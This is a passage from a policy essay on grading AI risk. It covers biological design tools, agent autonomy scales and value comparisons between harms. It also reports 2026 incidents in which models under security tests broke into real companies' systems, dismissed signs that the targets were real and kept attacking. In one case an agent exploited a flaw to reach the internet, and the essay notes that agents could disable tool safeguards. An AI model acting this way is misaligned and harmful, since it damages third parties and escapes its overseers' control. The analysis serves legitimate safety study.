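The protein-design tool among the four example systems is one of many specialised AI tools for biology. Others predict the shapes of proteins or help researchers develop vaccines. Developers train these tools on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, and many do only one kind of task. Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. Most pose little danger, but a few could help someone make a biological weapon. A scale that assumes narrow systems are low-risk will rank those few far too low.

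Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of specialised biological tools from those of language models. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that the usual worry about a chatbot is that it could help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools might let experts do something new. When Halstead wrote, novices could rarely use the biological tools, which required programming skills as well as knowledge of biology.

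### Why compute and generality are poor guides

A 2023 US executive order set a special reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Halstead counted only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. A lower threshold would have caught more models, but not necessarily the dangerous ones, because these models do such different jobs. The government revoked the order in January 2025 (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*).

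It can also be hard to say which tools are narrow. Manlangit and colleagues compiled a list of protein-engineering models from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Their list left out several influential protein models because the database classes them as "general purpose".

Biological tools are also harder to test. Testers mostly check whether a chatbot would give a novice dangerous information that experts already have. Halstead points out that a similar test of a biological tool might create new dangerous information, and that checking the result could require risky laboratory work. He therefore recommends that governments start by reviewing published research on each tool's abilities.

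A regulator would also have to deal with many more developers. A handful of companies make the most advanced chatbots, but research groups in many countries make biological tools, often cheaply. Most of the leading biological tools are open source, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

### The Global Risk Index

The most thorough attempt to rank these tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, published with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, describes how the team made it:

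1. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments.
2. It found 1,131 tools, 890 of them through a search of the scientific literature and the rest through experts and targeted searches.
3. It narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier of their field, and then to 57, chosen to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse.
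4. It assessed each of the 57 on two criteria. One was how useful the tool's abilities would be for misuse, and the other was how mature and available the tool was.
5. It combined the two assessments into a composite score, which put each tool in one of three bands.

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
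| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

More than 60 per cent of the Red tools are open source. The team deliberately chose advanced tools to score, so the results don't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The 13 Red tools are about 1 per cent of the 1,131, but the team didn't score 1,074 of those, and some of them might also deserve a high rating.

The index improves on compute thresholds and lists of intended uses because a small tool developed for medicine can still reach the top band. But like other composite grades, the band doesn't show its components, so readers can't tell from it whether a tool mainly needs tests of its abilities or limits on access.

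Outsiders can't look up the parts either, because the public index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues think this is a deliberate precaution. The precaution is sensible, since a list of the most dangerous tools would help an attacker, but it also stops independent researchers from checking whether a particular tool belongs in its band.

### Two later scoring tools

RAND followed the index in February 2026 with a method for scoring AI-enabled biological design on two axes. According to Think Tank Weekly, a site that summarises policy research, the axes are the severity of the biological change and how capable a person must be to make it. The second axis partly reflects probability, because more people can carry out a task that requires less skill. Unlike the index's criteria, the new method explicitly scores the user's skill.

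RAND is also building a successor to the index that it can keep up to date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within about 18 months of the research, so a fixed list is soon outdated. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned system that would search the web for new tools and use a language model to help sort them before experts assess them. The system would show summaries to the public and details to trusted government users.

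The observatory would also include a calculator. Developers would enter their model's features and release plans, and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND specifies that the result wouldn't be a safety certificate. A calculator would reach university laboratories that company frameworks leave out, but it would depend on developers answering honestly and knowing how others might misuse their work.

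### Comparing a Red tool with a model rated High

OpenAI rates general-purpose models High or Critical for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic has thresholds for help with biological weapons. These ratings and the index cover the same broad kind of harm, so this should be one of the easier places to compare a narrow system with a general one. Their criteria overlap only in part:

| Criterion | Global Risk Index | Company capability ratings |
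|---|---|---|
| Ability | Whether a tool's functions could aid misuse | Whether a model could help cause severe biological harm |
| User's skill | Not a separate criterion | Part of some thresholds, such as Anthropic's for people with basic technical training |
| Maturity | Part of the score | Not a separate criterion |
| Availability | Part of the score | Not part of the rating; companies deal with access through safeguards |
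| Effect of the top grade | A recommendation to act | Safeguards that the company has committed to in advance |

The two scales match most closely on ability and differ most clearly on availability. If a company published the weights of a general-purpose model it had kept on its own servers, the model's capability rating would stay the same, but it could move into a higher band under the index's criteria. A tool rated Red on the index might therefore be less capable than a model rated High but much easier to get.

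An assessor could ignore how available each system is and compare only their abilities, but the ranking might still depend on the user. For example, a general model might help novices a great deal but teach experts nothing, while a design tool that novices can't operate might give experts a new ability. The model would then add more danger than the tool when the user is a novice, and less when the user is an expert. To rank them overall, the assessor would need to know how many novices and experts might attempt an attack and how much harm they could do.

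GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a possible way to compare specialised tools with chatbots. It uses a model with six parameters to estimate how AI capability thresholds might affect the risk to society. The parameters range from how many people have the resources and intent for an attack to how many people might die. In principle, assessors could apply the same model to a specialised tool and compare how much it and a chatbot each change the estimated risk. Their estimates would draw on case studies, surveys and interviews with experts, so they would have the same wide margins of error as other estimates of rare catastrophes.

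Until someone makes such estimates for both kinds of system, "Red" and "High" don't belong on the same scale. Each is a reason to examine a system more closely, but neither shows that it is riskier than a system with the other label. The labels also have different practical effects, because a company has promised to act on its own ratings, while no developer has to act on the index. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents and found none with an enforceable duty that begins when an AI tool produces a protein design. Existing controls start later, for example when someone orders genetic material.

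### RAND's tests of agents with biological tools

In all these ratings, a tool and a general model count as separate systems, but a general agent may be able to operate the tool. Zakaria warns that connecting biological tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents can already operate biological AI tools and laboratory equipment.

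In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the first steps of this for RAND. They built agents on seven language models, four with private weights (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three with open weights (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

The first experiment tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. The agents answered 61 questions, each both as multiple choice with 53 options and in their own words. In 32 questions, they only had to identify a tool that performs a certain function, and six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent on the multiple-choice version. The other 29 questions described a research goal that carried some risk, and many scores fell to between 30 and 70 per cent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but the models also did worse on the questions they answered.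 Lee and colleagues caution that the second set may simply have been harder.

The second experiment tested whether agents could operate a tool without human help. Lee and colleagues chose two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priorities, installed the software in advance and set simplified tasks. They ran each task ten times with each combination of model and instruction detail. Agents that attempted the tasks with the first tool often succeeded. Results with the second were more mixed, partly because the agents struggled to combine data from different sources. Many failures came from a single mistake in an otherwise reasonable approach. Extra biological information in the instructions did not reliably help.

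These results show that agents can do some work that used to require a specialist, but not that an agent and a tool together can produce anything dangerous. The team did no laboratory work and didn't check whether any of the protein designs would function. The tests also had no human participants, so they don't measure how much an agent would help a novice.

The tests probably understate what people could do with these agents. Nobody corrected an agent when it went wrong, and the researchers did not try to get round refusals. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the tasks with the first tool, or their providers' filters blocked the tasks, so how well they can use it is largely unknown. The tests also used models from before GPT-6 Astra. But a real project would use several tools in sequence, and agents that succeed with one tool at a time may not manage that.

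The refusals matter for ranking because they vary by model. The open-weight models refused far less often but were about as good at identifying tools by function. A biological tool that anyone can download may therefore be harder to misuse through one company's agent than through another's.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human experts on three specialised biology tasks that could be done on a computer. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, although the agents did less well on a task that required new reasoning than on tasks with well-documented methods. This makes it hard to argue that only specialists could do the computer work, but it leaves open how well a novice would do with an agent's help, especially in a laboratory.

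### Who gets the grade for a combination

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, published the brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* on 31 July 2026. The brief draws on conversations with experts, not on new experiments. It identifies two ways in which an agent combined with biological tools could be more dangerous than either alone. An agent could lower the barriers to entry by choosing and running tools for people who lack the skills. It could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts combine several tools into something more powerful.

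An invented example shows why separate grades miss this. Suppose researchers give a harmless but difficult design task to people with some scientific training and no experience with such tools:

| What participants can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither the tool nor the agent | 2% |
| The tool only | 4% |
| The agent only | 5% |
| Both | 40% |

Used alone, the tool raises the success rate by 2 percentage points and the agent raises it by 3. Adding these gains to the starting rate gives 7 per cent, but 40 per cent of participants succeed when they have both. The other 33 points come from combining the two, and testing each one separately would miss them.

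An assessor could instead measure what each adds when the other is already available. The tool then adds 35 points and the agent 36, for a total of 71, but having both adds only 38, so this method counts most of the gain twice. Double counting would be acceptable for deciding on safeguards, since restricting either the tool or the agent would prevent most of the gain, but it would overstate total risk.

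The assessor could divide the gain without double counting by averaging each system's two figures. The tool would get 18.5 points and the agent 19.5, for a total of 38. But the tool's share would change whenever someone released a better agent, even if the tool stayed the same, so a fixed grade for the tool couldn't reflect its share.

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to test agents and biological tools together. This is the right test, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Pairing each of the index's 57 tools with each of RAND's seven models would make 399 pairs, and allowing two tools at a time would add more than 11,000 combinations. Testing only the 13 Red tools, one at a time, would leave 91 pairs. Although its bands can't be compared with company ratings, the index helps evaluators decide which tools to give the agents first.

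It is less clear who should run these tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that AI companies can monitor how their own agents interact with biological tools but can't monitor the wider range of tools. Tool developers can't see which agents people will use with their tools. Safeguards built into a tool may not be enough either. The Forum cites experimental work suggesting that agents could ignore or disable them.

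A workable record for a biological tool would therefore need at least two scores, one for a skilled person using it alone and one for a less skilled person using it with a strong agent. Evaluators would have to record the agent and the test date with the second score. They could then repeat the test with newer agents, and a tool could move from Amber to Red even if its developers had stopped updating it years ago.

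## What changes when a model can act

Connecting an agent to a biological tool can create a danger that neither has alone, even though the model inside the agent stays the same. Something similar happens whenever a developer gives a chatbot's model access to an email account or a payment system. Some people treat the resulting agent as a more powerful tool, further along the same scale. Others think acting needs its own score, because neither a system's purpose nor its capability shows what it has permission to do.

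Campbell and Siegel (2025) take the second view in *The AI Risk Matrix*. Their framework, from the AI data company Scale, originally graded a situation by the user's intent and the system's responsibility. They added a third dimension, "model agency", which runs from tools through agents to groups of interacting agents. A model may count as a tool at first and as an agent once it can browse the web and run code.

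Whether acting needs its own dimension depends partly on what the scale measures. Suppose one in 1,000 emails that a model drafts contains a harmful mistake, and users catch nine in ten of these mistakes before sending. Out of 10,000 drafts, ten contain a harmful mistake and one of those is sent. If an agent sends the emails itself, all ten are sent. An expected-harm scale can reflect this difference without a new dimension, because losing the human check makes harm ten times as likely. But capability ratings and use-based tiers would usually grade the two products alike.

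### Ladders of autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy is the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering society. At level 0, a person does all the driving. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 car helps with both while the driver supervises. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A level 4 car drives itself in set conditions without needing a person to take over, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a human could.

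These levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, not how safe the car is. A slow level 4 shuttle on a closed campus may endanger fewer people than a level 2 car whose driver has stopped paying attention on a motorway.

British law uses the division of control to help decide who is liable for an accident. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five similar levels for AI agents. Users would carry most of the liability at the two lowest levels, and developers would take on more as users lost control. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but two agents at the same level could do very different amounts of harm.

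Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the agent, which helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice while the agent leads the work |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only when the agent is stuck or reaches a risky step |
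| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer could therefore put the same model at level 1 in one product, where the user directs the work, and at level 5 in another, where the user only observes.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks narrow and general systems in one table by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman". It puts AlphaFold in the top narrow class and the ChatGPT of the time in the lowest general class. A second table lists levels of autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, with the performance that makes each level possible and examples of the risks it brings. These include excessive trust in AI consultants and misaligned goals in fully autonomous agents. This second table is closer to a risk scale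 than the other ladders are, but it doesn't estimate how likely or severe those harms are.

An agent that sends meeting reminders unsupervised could be at the top of Feng and colleagues' ladder. A system that proposes drug doses for a doctor to approve would be lower, although its mistakes could kill someone. So the ladders measure control, and an assessor needs information besides the level to estimate risk.

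### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) scored risk and autonomy separately. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, from customers who build products on its models. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 on both scales. A risk of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores:

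| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

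The table shows that neither score can replace the other. It doesn't show that autonomous actions are generally safer, because Anthropic selected these groups for scoring high on risk or autonomy.

Most actions scored low on risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few groups scored high on both. Of the groups Anthropic listed, the one with the highest average risk (6.0) also had an autonomy score of 8.0. That group involved planting hidden security flaws and may have come from tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether actions were real or simulated. It gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, and it advises using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements.

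About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when no one was involved. If each action independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible action. Real actions aren't independent, but a score per action can still understate the risk of a long task.

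The study also followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in.

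Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unbroken work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, so capability alone probably doesn't explain it. Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, and is "not a fixed property of a model or system."

These figures come from one company, and nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can check results fairly easily. The figures also predate the strongest models of 2026, and outsiders have little to compare them with. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents. Only four had a published safety document about the agent itself, and the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. A regulator who wanted to score agents by how people use them would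 have to ask the companies for most of the information.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies found that models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to break into fictional targets inside closed environments, but the environments had a working internet connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which models had affected organisations the company hadn't meant to test, three in all. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew that this was wrong. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

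Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. When one of Meta's models entered another company's systems, Meta also blamed a configuration error by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

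Not every case began with a mistake of this kind. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these incidents with one at OpenAI, where an agent exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

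The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Google said that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google didn't consider the incidents a case of misalignment. In July, Anthropic had similarly called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind in September, after a fuller investigation found that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had recklessly continued with their tasks.

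Claude Opus 4.7 identified one target as a real company in its written reasoning but carried on, apparently treating the company as part of the exercise. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of another incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither permissions nor capability would predict these differences.

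### What the scales would have recorded beforehand

An assessor who graded these tests in advance would probably have made entries like these:

| Basis of the scale | Likely entry before the test | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Security testing, which isn't a listed high-risk use | The systems the model could reach |
| Capability | An estimate of hacking ability, which the test would refine | Whether the model could reach real targets |
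| Expected harm | Close to zero, because the environment was closed | The chance that it was open |
| Several dimensions | High autonomy, little live oversight, no outside access | The fact that the last entry was false |

A use-based scale can reasonably rank testing as low risk, because testing is meant to make models safer. But in a security test, testers instruct a model to attack something, often without its usual safeguards, and this is harmless only while the test environment stays closed.

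A capability scale would have given a better warning, since a model that can break into a simulated network can probably break into some real ones. But a rating below the top level would not have been reassuring, because according to Anthropic's first report, its models used basic techniques on weakly protected systems. A company also can't wait for the rating before deciding how securely to run the tests, since the tests produce some of the evidence for the rating.

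The search now gives a starting point for estimating expected harm, which is six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But this average mixes closed environments with open ones, and the search missed the runs that contained the fourth incident. An assessor before 2026 would have had no such count and might not have listed a faulty test as a pathway to harm.

Scoring several dimensions would have exposed the long periods without supervision. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. But access mattered most, and a form filled in by the company or its testing partner would have recorded it wrongly unless someone had checked the connection itself.

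### Does EU law cover models still in testing?

Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that all the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta happened in evaluations, not in customers' products. At least one of the models was an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This matters in Europe because the AI Act mainly regulates products on the market.

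The European Commission says the Act already covers such dangers. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of the most advanced models must reduce each model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office has also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

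Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers these tests point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but these incidents don't fit that category well. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Anthropic and Google meant to test their models inside a simulation, and the models reached real systems by accident.

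Other lawyers think the Act may cover even purely internal models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, along with objections based on its research exemptions.

The Commission's case seems strongest for a model that its provider later releases. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, and a provider can know this before release. Legislators would have had little reason to set that deadline if every duty began with the first sale. The case is weaker for a research model that nobody outside the company ever uses. A court could accept the Commission's view for Mythos 5 and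 reject it for the internal model, although the two were about equally capable and both entered real systems.

Even if the Act applies, some of its remedies are better suited to products on the market than to models still being tested. A recall, for example, does little when no customer has the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the safety problems.

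California's SB 53 avoids part of this dispute by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The break-ins were probably too small to count as catastrophes under that law. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure, which would apply to the test whether or not the model was on the market.

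### Scoring each deployment

The incidents support scoring what an agent has permission to do, whether people can reverse its actions, and who oversees it. With the same model, a network setting determined whether an exercise was harmless or became a real break-in. Safeguards also mattered, since Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

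Ordinary capability tests also leave out much of what a deployer needs to know. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on tests for agents and found that no test met all six of its criteria for public bodies, which included realistic tasks and measures of cost and fairness. A high score may show that an agent can process a benefits claim, but not whether an official will notice when the agent treats someone unfairly.

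People who think a capability rating already covers a model's ability to act can reply that permissions are too easy to change or misjudge. A customer can connect a new account in minutes, and two experienced companies were wrong about whether their test environment was closed. A regulator who assumes that a model will have powerful tools doesn't have to trust anyone's description of its access. That is a good reason to base a developer's security on the worst case, but not to give a supervised writing assistant the same grade as an agent that makes payments unsupervised.

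The OpenAI incident raises a harder problem, because the agent gained access that nobody had given it. Suppose a set-up error leaves one test environment in 10,000 open. A weak model gets out only in that case, while a stronger one can also break out of one closed environment in 100. In 10,000 runs, the weak model gets out once and the strong one about 101 times, although both have the same permissions on paper. Restrictions should therefore count for less when a model is good at getting round them, so an assessor can't score permissions without knowing how capable the model is.

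A deployment score should rest on checks as well as the deployer's description. Engineers can try to connect to the outside from within a closed environment, undo a sample of the agent's actions, and plant mistakes to see whether the person in charge stops them in time. They should run these checks for security tests as well as for products.

Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because experienced users tend to supervise by watching and intervening. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. Its evidence comes mostly from programming, where users can often test the result before relying on it. An agent that only drafts code in a separate copy of a project can safely work for an hour before anyone looks, but advance approval makes more sense for one that transfers money or moves chemicals, because there may be no time to intervene.

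## Whether unlike harms can be compared, and whether assessors agree

Deciding whether a hiring tool that discriminates is worse than a protein-design tool with a tiny chance of causing mass death requires a value judgment, so engineers can't check the answer the way they can check whether an agent has internet access. A scale for all AI also has a measurement problem, because two people with the same values may still grade the same system differently.

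### No common unit, or no order at all

In her introduction to the collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguished incommensurability from incomparability. Two harms are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. Joseph Raz had used "incommensurable" for roughly the second idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

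People can sometimes rank harms that have no common unit. For example, nearly everyone would say that losing a leg is worse than being insulted. Ranking is difficult when neither harm is obviously worse.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects 1,000 women a year because they are women, and a protein-design tool has a one-in-a-million chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. A careful panel can't call either system worse. The small-improvement argument tries to show that they aren't equally bad either:

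1. Suppose the two systems are equally bad.
2. The hiring tool's developer fixes a minor fault, and the tool now rejects 990 women a year. It is clearly less bad than before.
3. If the systems were equally bad to begin with, the improved hiring tool must now be less bad than the design tool.
4. But the panel still can't call either one worse.
5. So the systems weren't equally bad to begin with.

Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurability in his sense, and held that reason doesn't settle the choice in such cases. Chang argued instead, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Applied to this example, Chang's reasoning starts with a hiring tool that rejects one woman a year, which is clearly less bad than the design tool. If rejections rise one at a time, it would be odd for a single extra one to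 make the two systems impossible to compare. They therefore remain comparable even when neither is worse and they aren't equal.

Critics doubt the fourth step. The panel may hesitate only because it doesn't know which system is worse. The philosopher John Broome explains such cases by vagueness, meaning that "worse than" may have no sharp boundary, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald.

A regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute, but the dispute does limit what a scale can do. A complete ranking would have to record the panel's hesitation as a tie. The original and improved hiring tools would then both tie with the design tool, and so with each other, even though the original is clearly worse. Ordered tiers of legal duties avoid this contradiction because systems in the same tier needn't be equally bad.

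### How governments compare harms anyway

Governments often compare deaths with money through the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. At that value, a crash barrier that costs $5 million and prevents half an expected death is worth building, because its benefit is valued at $6.6 million.

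Health services often use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. A treatment that gives someone ten years at a quality of 0.7 produces seven QALYs. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, for many years used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so it would have considered spending of up to about £210,000 on this treatment.

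Neither method suits the hiring tool, because a woman it rejects may be in perfect health. Economists could ask people how much they would pay to avoid discrimination, but richer people can offer more, and many would object to paying anything for equal treatment. The unit can also be unfair. Disability groups object that an extra year of life for a disabled person can count for less in QALYs, and US law bars Medicare from using QALYs as a threshold to decide what it covers.

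Many lawyers have the more basic objection that a fundamental right is supposed to protect a person even when other people would gain more from its violation. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were likely to die anyway. By similar reasoning, a company can't excuse discrimination against women by showing that it spent the money this saved on preventing biological attacks.

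Courts weigh many rights against other interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits that are necessary, proportionate and respect the essence of the right. But judges weigh the reasons in each case, including whether a milder measure would work, rather than assigning a fixed value to each violation.

The AI Act uses one high-risk tier for threats to health, safety and fundamental rights. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission, providers and deployers will still have to assess and quantify risks when they update the list of uses or apply the rules.

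Defenders of a common scale reply that regulators already trade such harms against each other whenever they set a budget. Suppose a regulator can fund one more inspector, to work on either hiring or biology. In hiring, the inspector would prevent 500 unfair rejections a year. In biology, the inspector would reduce the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people by 1 in 10 million, which prevents a tenth of an expected death a year. If the regulator chooses hiring, it has implicitly treated 5,000 unfair rejections as at least as important as one expected death.

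Unstated trade-offs can also be wasteful. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues found that some American measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. Moving money from the most expensive measures to cheaper ones could have saved more lives.

Limited budgets force regulators to choose which harms to address, and regulators should be open about how they choose. But having to choose doesn't prove that one way of weighing harms is correct, since people also have to choose between options that reason doesn't rank. The lawyers' objection also remains, because they can accept that inspectors are scarce and still deny that preventing one harm justifies allowing another. Rough comparisons are defensible for deciding where to look first, but much less so for deciding which violations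 to allow.

### Ranking kinds of harm

Researchers have tried to put very different AI harms on one scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For risks within their expertise, the experts estimated the likelihood of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, civil rights and privacy.

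The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations added no new safeguards against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper, lists these as the five most severe without new safeguards:

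| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order of the top five means little. The survey counted any of three outcomes as a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. Each percentage therefore covers all three outcomes and does not give the chance of a million deaths alone.

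Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, less than a hundredth of the US transport figure. At the "substantial" level, the survey matched 1 to 99 casualties with losses of $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. The implied dollar value per person therefore differs about tenfold between the two levels. The paper acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. It also warns that small changes in the thresholds could move some risks across the 10 per cent line.

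When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, but it appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The experts may care about something the severity scale did not measure, or they may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields.

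The results may also depend on whom the organisers invite. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers concentrated more on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers concentrated more on anticipating dangers from new capabilities. A language model classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as not engaging substantively with the tensions between the two fields. A panel drawn mostly from one field could easily neglect the other's concerns, though these findings don't prove that the two groups would rank the same harms differently.

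A second method uses recorded incidents instead of forecasts. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) draws on a public collection of AI incidents whose harms human annotators have labelled. Its measure summarises how the harms in each category are distributed across severity levels, and it needs only the order of those levels. Political and physical harms ranked highest, and the ranking stayed stable when the team changed the severity order or added errors to the labels.

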